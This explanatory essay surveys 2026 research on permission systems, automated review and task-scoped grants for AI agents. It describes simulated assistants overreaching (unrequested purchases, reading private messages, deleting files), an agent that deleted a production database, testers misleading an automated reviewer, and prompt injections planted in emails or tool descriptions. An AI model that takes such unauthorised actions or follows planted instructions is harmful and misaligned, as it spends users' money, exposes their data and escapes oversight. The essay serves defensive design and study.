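In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) use 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use to illustrate how automated review reduces interruptions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without any review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the remaining 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

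Most of the reduction in prompts therefore comes from the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a similar finding from Anthropic, that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox works only if someone sets its limits correctly, but it doesn't require a judgment about each action.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases where an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues didn't test people on the same cases, so the result can't confirm Anthropic's comparison. They also saw users write the same overly broad Python rules. They warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer is never shown what an agent does inside the sandbox.

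OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that, unlike Anthropic's, also reads the results of relevant tool calls and the messages the agent has shown the user. That gives it more context, such as where a job number came from, but exposes it to text that an attacker may have planted.

When a user overrides a refusal in Codex, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. This avoids a common fault of "always allow" buttons, which turn approval of one command into lasting permission.

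### Which decisions still need a person

By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan. In October, Anthropic had also announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its main paid plans. The August figures cover only Claude Code, though, and success with code is limited evidence about agents that deal with other people. A developer can reverse many mistakes because a coding project usually keeps old versions of its files, but a message sent to a customer can't be undone that way.

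Users seem cautious. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks, and one wouldn't use it at all. But most of them clicked "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, so their stated caution may not predict what they do when busy.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. In its March account, Anthropic distinguishes people who approve everything by habit from people who check each action carefully, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for the careful group. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who leaves several sessions running in auto mode but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. He then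 checks each review before it goes out, which he can do properly because he isn't also approving every search and test.

Some users supervise by watching and interrupting instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work well when an agent goes wrong gradually, but it would have been too slow to save the PocketOS database.

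Even careful review can fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident, and some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. Asking people to concentrate harder is unlikely to fix this, because the participants already believed they had checked.

A more useful prompt would describe what an action will do and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, whether the user can undo it. A developer might well approve a technical command to remove a storage volume, but would be unlikely to approve "permanently delete the live customer database and its backups". Writing the second prompt requires knowing what the volume contains. At PocketOS, Railway was better placed to provide that information than the coding agent, so the service that will carry out an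 action may have to supply part of the prompt.

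## Letting users set rules in advance

A user who doesn't want to keep answering the same question can set a standing rule in advance, which the software applies to every later action of a given kind. The rule usually lets the agent go ahead, makes it ask first, or forbids the action, as the settings in Claude's apps do.

Setting rules in advance lets the user decide calmly, before an agent is waiting for an answer, but without seeing the specific cases. An "allow" rule covers actions nobody had in mind when it was set, much as a writ of assistance covered unforeseen searches, and a "never" rule can block something the user badly wants later.

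### An experiment with three designs

In August 2026 Yan tested how well such rules work for people outside the software industry. Each of 113 U.S. residents supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a ride to the airport and travel plans. Eleven of the actions, such as booking the ride for $35, were necessary for the day's stated goals. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to phone the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly that the user was traveling, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

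One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight through and sending ten to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories, so they ran automatically for that group.

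| | Approved everything | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This means that about 1.4 more of the seven unrequested actions went through per person. In all three groups, most of the necessary actions went ahead.

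The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but did not reliably save time. The estimated saving was 12.9 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from a 46-second saving to a 21-second loss. This is partly because the day was short; people set their rules once, so the savings should add up over weeks of use. The weaker blocking is the more serious problem, and participants showed no sign of noticing it. They felt about as much in control as the other two groups did.

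### Why the rules blocked so little

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent is about to act, so these participants mostly still approved actions one at a time. When the assistant asked them about overreach, they approved 133 of 199 actions. "Allow" rules automatically approved only 15 more.

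This explains how the overreach got through, but not why people approved so much of it. People who were asked to approve every action said yes to only 40% of the same seven actions, compared with 67% among people who had set rules. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the rule-setters saw fewer prompts. Some cautious people had chosen "never" and so weren't asked, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-setters let through 60% of the overreach even if every automatic block counts as a refusal. Perhaps they felt they had already made the real decision when they set the rule and treated the prompt as a formality, but the experiment can't test that.

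The objection that an action stops being overreach once the user approves it is most convincing for the phone call to the airport, which seems to do little harm and which all 31 rule-setters who were asked approved. Without that call, the rule-setters still approved 61% of requests, compared with 32% for the participants who reviewed every action. Some approvals also contradicted the answers the same people had given to questions about similar actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, someone had said the assistant should never do such a thing but then set an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases the person approved the action when it came up.

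The categories gave people a good reason to choose "ask". "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass the user had not, so "allow" would have permitted both and "never" would have blocked both. The four rules expressed only what an agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate this from what the user asked for.

Mixed categories can't be the whole explanation, though. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing else, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know what situations would come up, and keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible. Even people with settled views hesitated to make them binding. In 22 cases, a participant had given the same firm answer, "allow" or "never", to both earlier questions about a category, but only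 11 of those cases led to the matching rule.

### What the firm rules did

The 26 firm rules covered 46 overreach actions, blocking 31 (67%) and letting 15 through. Of the actions that "ask" rules sent back to the user, 33% were blocked. The people who chose firm rules may differ from the rest, so this gap doesn't show that everyone should choose them. Someone who forbids an agent to read private messages would probably have refused the request anyway.

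The result also depends heavily on one category, private information. Ten people chose "never" for it, and their rules account for 20 of the 31 blocks. The other six "never" rules blocked 11 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required. A flat prohibition worked well only where the task needed nothing in the category. Users have to know in advance whether that is the case, which is difficult for a category as wide as "spend money".

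### How much weight the experiment can bear

Yan was the only author, and the study was a simulation that took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because partway through, recruitment continued only for the group that set rules, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the participants recruited before that change, only 16 had set rules, but the gap was if anything larger, at 25.0 points.

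The users' own rules blocked 14.5 points less overreach than automated review did, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, which guards against chance findings. The difference between the users' rules and approving everything remained significant after the correction.

The automated review in this experiment was also much weaker than Claude Code's auto mode, because the model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions and three necessary ones (the airport ride and two harmless deletions), and participants then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three necessary actions. Eighteen scripted actions are too few to show that a reviewer would do as well elsewhere.

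### Matching a rule to the right tools

A rule against deleting things is useful only if the software can identify which tools delete things. Tool names often don't make this clear, and an agent may find new tools while it works. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool from its name, description and accepted inputs. The program then applies the strictest matching rule. Yan hand-checked the labels used in the participants' simulated day, so labeling errors did not affect the results.

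In ordinary use they would. On 100 tools the model had not seen, its main label matched the human annotators' 90% of the time, but its full set of labels matched only 69% of the time. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. This helped so little because the model was usually confident, even when it was wrong. The model also gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels on different runs when it labeled each tool ten times.

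The test set deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate for typical ones may be lower. On the other hand, nobody tried to fool the model, whereas the developer of a malicious tool could describe a function that deletes files as one that "organizes" them. The labels also describe what a tool can do rather than what a particular call will do, so a tool that can both list and delete files is treated the same whether it is listing or deleting.

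### How other systems state and enforce rules

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 permission systems, all from 2024 to 2026, which differ widely in how users specify what an agent may do.

| How users state their rules | Proposed systems |
|---|---|
| They don't; the software works out permissions from the request or its context | 5 |
| In ordinary language | 6 |
| By labeling information as private or public | 3 |
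| By picking from fixed options, such as "always", "once" and "never" | 5 |
| By filling in a structured rule | 2 |
| By writing anything they like, including program code | 1 |

The total is 22 because *AC4A* (2026) offers two ways to set rules. One is to type a request such as "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", which a language model turns into a formal permission. The user can check and edit the permission before it takes effect. This check is a sensible use of the user's attention, since one permission can govern hundreds of later actions. It assumes that the user can tell whether the permission matches the request.

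How a rule is enforced matters as much as how it is worded. In 12 of the 21 systems, ordinary code checks the agent's actions and always gives the same result for the same input. In others, a language model judges each action or writes the checking code, so a prompt injection might influence the check. Michael and Roesner looked for systems that require little effort from the user, define rules formally and enforce them with ordinary code, but none of the 21 does all three. One reason is that people prefer to state rules in ordinary language, and making those rules precise usually takes a model.

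Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. In those two, a user who discovers a mistake during a long session would have to end the session to fix it. Withdrawing a permission also may not do what the user expects. Under *AC4A*, a user might allow access to October's calendar and later grant a wider permission that includes October. If the user removes either permission, the other still allows access to October, so the user has to keep track of such overlaps.

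Commercial agents were generally better than the research systems at letting users change their minds, but worse at giving them an option between constant prompts and an automated reviewer. In Codex, for example, automated review applied to every tool in a session or to none. The Claude chatbot had three settings, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", but it did not always ask under "Needs approval", so no setting guaranteed that it would ask every time. Michael and Roesner reproduced this failure to ask at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

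### Turning one decision into a wider rule

Software can build rules from the answers a user gives while the agent works, so the user doesn't have to write every rule in advance. "Always Allow" buttons already do this crudely, since one click during a search for a price list can let the agent search every folder on the computer from then on.

*Options, Not Clicks* proposes ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices. When the agent first tries to search a sales folder, the user can allow searches of only the current file or of the whole folder. If the user allows the whole folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but the user gets a new prompt before the agent searches the home directory. ConLeash compares each action with the existing rules on four points: where the information comes from, where it will go, how sensitive it is, and what the action does. A rule covers an action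 only if the action stays within the rule's limits on all four, so permission to read a folder doesn't include permission to delete its contents or email them to a stranger.

Users of ConLeash can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to outsiders. The software tracks sensitive material even after the agent has compressed it into another file. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.

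The 16 people who tried ConLeash chose its limited "Always Allow" options 3.5 times as often as they chose the unlimited version in an ordinary system. This fits the idea that Yan's participants avoided firm rules partly because the categories were so broad. People may be more willing to set a rule in advance when it covers less. However, granting standing permissions more often doesn't show that people picked the right limits.

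Choosing that limit is the hard part. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs for software that helps users manage an agent's permissions. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that a rule suited to one case did not always fit a later one.

An example from Brigham and colleagues shows why. Someone emails the agent and asks it to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or an impostor, and perhaps only the user can tell. If the user says yes, the resulting rule could cover that sender, everyone in the family, or anyone who asks about the reunion. Software can work out which of these is narrowest, but it can't tell from the user's answer which one the user meant. It is safest to start with the narrowest rule and ask again when a request falls outside it, although the user will then get more prompts.

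Brigham and colleagues found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that no design worked best in every setting. They used three simulated users, so they tested how the designs respond to assumed behavior, including fatigue, and not how real people would behave.

The user needs to see whichever rule the software picks and be able to undo it. Two of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey update their rules from the user's choices but provide no way to prevent or reverse the update. A hurried click can then become a lasting permission that the user doesn't know about.

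### Predicting what a user would allow

Some researchers want software to predict the user's decision, so that the user has to answer even fewer questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 203 Americans to imagine training a future assistant. For each request for information, such as passport details to book a trip, participants could always share it, share it once, refuse once, or always refuse.

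Wu and colleagues' participants gave firm answers much more often than Yan's did. When the assistant needed the information, 34% of answers were "always" and 11% were "never", about 45% in total, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked about different things. But Wu and colleagues named a particular piece of information, app and purpose, which probably made it easier to give a firm answer.

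The prediction model combined a user's own past answers with those of similar people. It matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time. When it made only its most confident predictions, 94.4% of them were correct. With no past answers from a user, it was right 66.9% of the time, but answers from just one to four earlier tasks improved its accuracy substantially.

How well this would work depends on the subject, and prediction is least reliable for the information people most want to protect. About 85% of participants would share either everything or nothing when the request concerned entertainment or smart-home devices, so prediction there is easy and a simple rule would do almost as well. For shopping, finance and travel, that figure was between 32% and 44%. Within travel, people answered "always" to 44% of requests involving their calendar but only 18% of those involving their cloud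 storage, where the assistant was looking for passport scans and visas. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data to test whether language models can imitate people's privacy choices, stresses how much the answers vary between users and contexts.

A more basic objection is that the model learns what people choose, which may not be what they would want if they understood the request. Wu and colleagues included some requests for information the assistant didn't need, and when participants wrongly believed the information was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that imitated them perfectly would be counted as accurate even though it repeated their mistake.

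Some predictions also have to agree with one another. An agent can't place an order without using a credit card, so predicting "yes" to the order and "no" to the card is contradictory. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) prevents this by multiplying probabilities. Suppose the model estimates a 90% chance that a user would let the agent fill a shopping cart and a 60% chance that the user would let it use the card. If someone who allowed both would allow the order 80% of the time, the model's estimate for the order is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%. The estimate for an action can therefore never exceed the estimate for any permission it depends on.

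Multiplying in this way treats the two earlier permissions as unrelated. In practice, a person who allows one will often allow the other, so the estimate may be too low. For a permission to spend money, an estimate that is too low is safer than one that is too high.

Cui and colleagues would use the predictions to show each user a batch of actions to approve together. The user still makes the final decision, but the batch resembles Android's old installation lists, which most people accepted without reading. Users have even less reason to look closely at a batch that already matches their habits. Leaving out actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone, and asking about those separately, would help. If the system wrongly predicts a "no", the user only has to answer one more question, but a wrongly predicted "yes" could send a passport scan to a stranger.

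## Permissions written for a single task

A task-scoped grant is a set of permissions written for one task and withdrawn when it ends. It follows the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder put into its standard form in 1975. Their version covers users as well as programs. They were mainly worried about accidents, and even a buggy program can't ruin a file it has no permission to write to.

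Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, described a different danger in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept its usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

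Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf. As a remedy, Hardy favored having the user give the compiler a permission along with the file name. The compiler would then write its statistics on its own authority and the debugging output on the user's.

A prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. An attacker who can't send mail from the user's account can plant text that gets the agent to send it. Surapani and colleagues describe this text as borrowing the user's authority. Common software for building agents does little to prevent this. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three such toolkits, including LangChain and one from the payments company Stripe. By default, they limit which tools an agent can use but don't authorize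 each call based on its details, such as the amount and the payee.

### Why organizations settled for roles

Giving an employee new permissions for every task takes a request, a decision and someone to remove the permissions afterwards. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that this work is why organizations assign permissions by role. Everyone in the finance department gets all the permissions finance staff might need. Many companies now set up AI agents the same way, with one fixed set of credentials.

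An agent's task usually arrives as written text, though, and software can read it before handing over any credentials. Noyan says such a decision takes milliseconds, whereas an employee's request would wait in a queue. So the old reason for settling for roles is much weaker for agents, as long as software can work out from the text what the task needs.

### Two ways for a grant to be wrong

An ideal grant of permissions covers exactly the actions a task needs. If it leaves out a needed action, the agent can't complete the task. If it includes unneeded actions, the agent can take them by mistake or an attacker can exploit them. The same grant can have both problems.

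Suppose the best flight to Lisbon costs $310, and a payment company emails the receipt instead of the airline.

| Grant | Needed but not granted | Granted but not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mailbox and a credit card | Nothing | Reading every other message, sending and deleting mail, and any other purchase up to the card's limit |
| The list of five permissions, with three airlines and a $400 cap | Opening the payment company's message | Paying either of the other two airlines, or paying almost $90 more than the fare |

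The list leaves much less exposed, but it stops the agent before the task is finished. Users notice a blocked task immediately, while exposure does no harm until something goes wrong, so people have a steady reason to loosen permissions. A test of any task-scoped system should therefore count the legitimate actions it refuses as well as the attacks it stops.

Counting the actions in each set isn't enough, because one unneeded permission to delete a mailbox matters more than ten permissions to look up fares. Nobody knows N exactly before the agent starts, so every system has to estimate it.

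### Choosing among the permissions a service offers

The simplest approach uses scopes that services already publish. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call, and treats a scope that allows more calls as more sensitive. It then solves an optimization problem to find the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in the plan. If the plan only reads mail, a read-only scope covers it, so MiniScope doesn't need to request one that also permits deletion.

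The agent starts with no access. MiniScope prompts the user to approve any missing scope. It keeps the credentials itself, so the agent never holds them, and forwards a call to the service only if an approved scope allows it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Commercial language models that chose the permissions directly scored only 70% to 83% for finding the smallest set, and open-source models scored 20% to 34%. An exact calculation works better once the plan is fixed. But MiniScope interrupts users to ask for confirmation. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it did so on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits.

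MiniScope can't grant permissions narrower than the scopes it chooses from, so it can't limit an agent to one receipt in Gmail. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the agent into making other calls within an approved scope.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorize each operation. Of the tasks built from Microsoft's table, 30% to 33% had at least two minimal sets, neither of which contained the other. The same was true of 3.2% of the tasks built from Google's. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often agents in actual use face this problem.

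One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two scopes is enough for this task. The first allows 286 operations across 10 services, and some of those operations change data. The second is Google's read-only credential, which allows 565 operations across 27 services. The second is better for someone worried about damage, while the first is probably better for someone worried about disclosure, so the right choice can't be calculated without knowing which harm the user fears more.

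Risk levels don't help much either. Microsoft gives its highest level to two permissions that both let an agent list and create records of what other apps may do, though one allows 11 operations and the other 355. Xu also asked six leading models to choose among grants in 1,708 cases. They picked a minimal grant 99% of the time, but in 22% of cases another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems sensible when there are two or three, each with a plain description.

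### Rules that tighten without asking

Limits on a tool's inputs can be much narrower than a scope. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses a grant as rules about tools and their arguments, the details the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. A rule might allow the agent to send a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary code checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

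A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the example from Shi and colleagues, Alice asks an agent to do whatever tasks are listed in an email titled "TODOs for the week".

1. At first the rules allow only a search for that email, by sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Alice's Slack account. The model proposes three more permissions: to read recent mail, look up the Slack account and send a Slack message. This expands the grant, so it needs approval.
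3. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name, and this takes effect without approval.
4. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the change would be an expansion and needs approval.

A change counts as an expansion if the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks this. Lowering the Lisbon cap from $400 to $350 would not need approval. Raising it to $420 would, and so would replacing one permitted airline with another, even though the number of permitted airlines stays the same. The model therefore can't expand its permissions without approval, even if it makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it.

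Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the software automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules, without later changes, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from reading the user's request before the agent saw anything an attacker could write.

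The tests measured wrongly refused calls only by their effect on task completion, and agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. This was partly because the researchers let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely in AgentDojo. Only 6% of the rule changes expanded an agent's permissions. A user who had to approve these expansions would rarely be interrupted, but would have to judge the kind of change an attacker wants each time. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, though a reviewer in a security experiment is likely to be more alert than someone waiting for a summary of their email.

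Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the rules. If the user lets an agent choose among three airlines, a planted review could still steer the agent to the worst one.

### Checking each call against the task

Some limits can't be set in advance because they depend on facts the agent hasn't discovered yet. A user might ask an agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The right amount is unknown until the agent checks the balance. A $500 cap would be safe enough for the bank, but it wouldn't restrict the agent to the amount the user asked for. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a user says to pay $100, a $500 spending limit doesn't mean the agent may pay $499.

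Their system, PAuth, treats the task itself as the permission. The user signs the text of the request, and every service involved receives a copy. Chase uses a language model with no access to outside material to translate the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the one call that Chase should expect: a transfer to the Citi card of one quarter of the balance Citi reports, if that balance exceeds $1,000.

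When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that ties the figure to that question. The agent passes the signed figure to Chase, which checks the signature and the condition and computes a payment of $300. Chase allows the agent to pay Citi $300, but asks the user if the agent tries to pay $301 or to pay someone else. The agent can't forge the balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

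Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 634 calls that departed from the user's task by changing an amount or recipient, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all of them, meaning that it would have asked the user. Of 100 legitimate tasks, 71 ran without a question as first worded, and all 100 did after the researchers reworded some of them.

The 29 were vague or referred to something outside the request. One asked the agent to "check and update my rent payment for the next month" without giving the new amount, and the reworded version specified $1,200. Another asked it to add a colleague to "the necessary channels", and the reworded version named two. The system's precision therefore depends on how precisely the user writes the request. This is the clearest experimental support so far for writing specific instructions, because the missing detail alone determined whether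 a request led to an automatic approval or an interruption.

The Lisbon request would need similar work. "Buy the cheapest direct flight from Boston on 12 March, if it is under $400" translates into a rule that a bank could check against signed fares, but "Book a flight to Lisbon for under $400" doesn't determine which flight, so the user would have to approve the payment.

An agent can fill in such gaps and show the user the revised request before the user signs it. This replaces many approvals with one, but the user has to read the request carefully. If a prompt injection has already reached the agent, the agent may fill in the attacker's address, and once the user signs, every service will treat that address as authorized.

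PAuth also requires each service to have a language model and see the text of the task, so a bank might learn that a payment is for a medical appointment. The test tasks were mostly clear and self-contained, and the researchers wrote the unwanted calls themselves. Real requests will produce more questions than the reworded ones did.

### How much legitimate work a narrow grant blocks

Noyan's evaluation is the most direct measure of wrongly withheld permissions. It used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments, 500 to train a small language model and 100 to test it. The model takes a task and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. Each permission counts for one, two or three points depending on its risk, and the 15 permissions total 31 points.

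Limiting each department to the permissions for its role removed 27.9% of those points. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%. That figure slightly overstates the system's performance, because it also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed. Even so, with the model alone, a task received permissions worth 4.89 points on average, of which only 0.53 points were unnecessary.

Together, the role limits and the model withheld at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this below 10% while meeting a minimum standard for precision, and no setting met both conditions. At one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model. But it also granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

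A fifth of tasks stopped for a missing permission, which is roughly in line with the other systems. PAuth interrupted 29 of its original 100 tasks with a question, and MiniScope did so on at least 18% of requests. The measures differ too much to rank the systems, but none keeps interruptions rare unless the user's wording helps.

Finer permissions would reduce both kinds of error. In Noyan's test, permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the unnecessary risk by weight, because it covered both harmless and sensitive tables. Noyan concludes that splitting up this permission would now help more than a better model.

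It also helps to apply some limits while the agent is working. Noyan tried rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and contacting outside websites. With the model switched off, these rules applied to everything a department's role allowed, and they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which would never have used both permissions. Checking when an agent tries to use the second permission should avoid nearly all of those refusals, though Noyan hasn't tested this.

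All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the 84.4% measures how much authority the system removed, not how many attacks it stopped. Noyan expects that an attacker who could alter a task's description would get the model to grant too much authority.

### The plan determines what the task needs

A task can have several possible sets N, although the discussion so far has assumed a single one that a system tries to estimate. The agent could search the user's mailbox for the Lisbon receipt, or download it from the airline's booking page, which requires no mailbox access. If it books through a travel agency instead of directly with the airline, the agency sees the passport number too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that can produce the same report either by processing records on the user's own machine or by sending them to an outside service, which would disclose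 the records to that service.

Under *Dalia*, a magistrate could let the officers decide how to carry out a search. But how an agent carries out a task often determines how much authority it needs. A system such as MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the plan the agent submits, so if that plan requires more access than the task does, the agent still gets the extra access.

Parkinson and colleagues therefore want to show the agent how much authority each option would use while it is still planning, an approach they call elastic least privilege. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3, and changing settings or other people's access 9. The authority used per minute is the total weight of the permissions the agent has borrowed, multiplied by a factor that rises as the session gets closer to the forbidden combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside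 world. If a fraction φ of these three parts is already present, the factor is 1/(1 − φ).

In the paper's example, an agent has to repair a public project's code. It has already read comments from strangers, so one of the three parts is present and the factor is 1.5. Borrowing permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the project adds a second part, which raises the factor to 3, so borrowing both permissions uses (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute.

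An agent that requests read and write access at the start and keeps both for 20 minutes spends 240 units of a limited budget that refills over time. One that reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access for another six, spends 93, including a small surcharge for the second request that raises the rate from 12 to 14 units a minute. An agent that runs out of budget loses all its borrowed permissions, so it has a practical reason to give them back early.

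No one has yet shown that agents respond to such prices. Parkinson and colleagues worry that an agent might ignore them, or save so much of its budget that it fails to finish the job. They propose comparing agents that only see the prices with agents that also face an enforced budget, which would show whether the information or the limit affects what agents do. An attacker who controlled an agent could also use the prices to find out which files are sensitive. The hard limits apply even if the agent ignores the prices, because separate software enforces them.

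### When the model misreads the task

In most of these systems, a language model interprets the user's words at some point. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making such a model more cautious overall would lead it to grant fewer unused or sensitive permissions but leave out more of the needed ones.

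Sharma and colleagues argue that PAuth's mistakes are mostly harmless because it blocks everything that doesn't match its rules. A bad payment would get through only if a mistaken rule exactly matched the agent's mistaken payment, which is very unlikely if the two errors are unrelated. But the agent and the bank may use similar models and misread a sentence in the same way. If the user means $400 including bags, and both models take it as the fare alone, the payment will match the rule and go through without anyone asking the user. Sharma and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the request is unambiguous.

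A system can instead account for its own uncertainty. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose that an agent act without asking only if the probability that the action is authorized reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. "Authorized" here means that the agent has understood the task, relied on acceptable information, used a permitted method and stayed within its authority.

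They don't say how high the threshold should be, but comparing the cost of asking with the expected loss from acting gives one answer. Suppose an interruption costs the user the equivalent of $1 and the user always answers correctly. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is the probability that the action is unauthorized times the harm it would do. Acting is better when that loss is no more than $1, so the threshold is 1 − ($1 / harm). The harm amounts below are hypothetical.

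| Action | Harm if unauthorized | Act without asking at or above |
|---|---|---|
| Save the receipt in a folder | $5 | 80% |
| Place a temporary hold on a fare | $20 | 95% |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | $400 | 99.75% |
| Give a seller the passport number | $5,000 | 99.98% |

An agent that is 97% sure it has found the right flight should hold the fare and ask before buying. Armesto and Kolb suggest the same division for business travel, where an agent might hold a fare but not purchase a ticket outside its limits. The hold keeps the price while the user decides, so waiting for an answer does less harm.

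The assumption that users always answer correctly is optimistic. If a user catches only half of the unauthorized purchases, asking prevents half as much harm, and the threshold for the ticket drops to 99.5%. By the same reasoning, an agent should never ask a user who approves everything. For a serious action, it would be better to refuse outright or to take the permission away.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, so that about 97% of the actions a model rates at 97% are authorized. Noyan's system uses a simple version of the rule. Its recommended setting requires a confidence of at least 0.8 to grant a high-risk permission, 0.6 for a medium-risk one and 0.4 for a low-risk one. Those cutoffs are far below the ones in the table, yet a fifth of tasks still lost a permission they needed. Requiring 0.8 for every permission raised that share to 27%. Requiring 99% would block most of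 the work unless the model were much better at telling needed permissions from unneeded ones.

Small risks also add up. If an agent takes 20 actions, each with an independent 99% chance of being authorized, the chance that all 20 are authorized is about 82%. Armesto and Kolb therefore want separate limits on whole sequences, since an institution may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted themselves.

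### Signed purchase mandates

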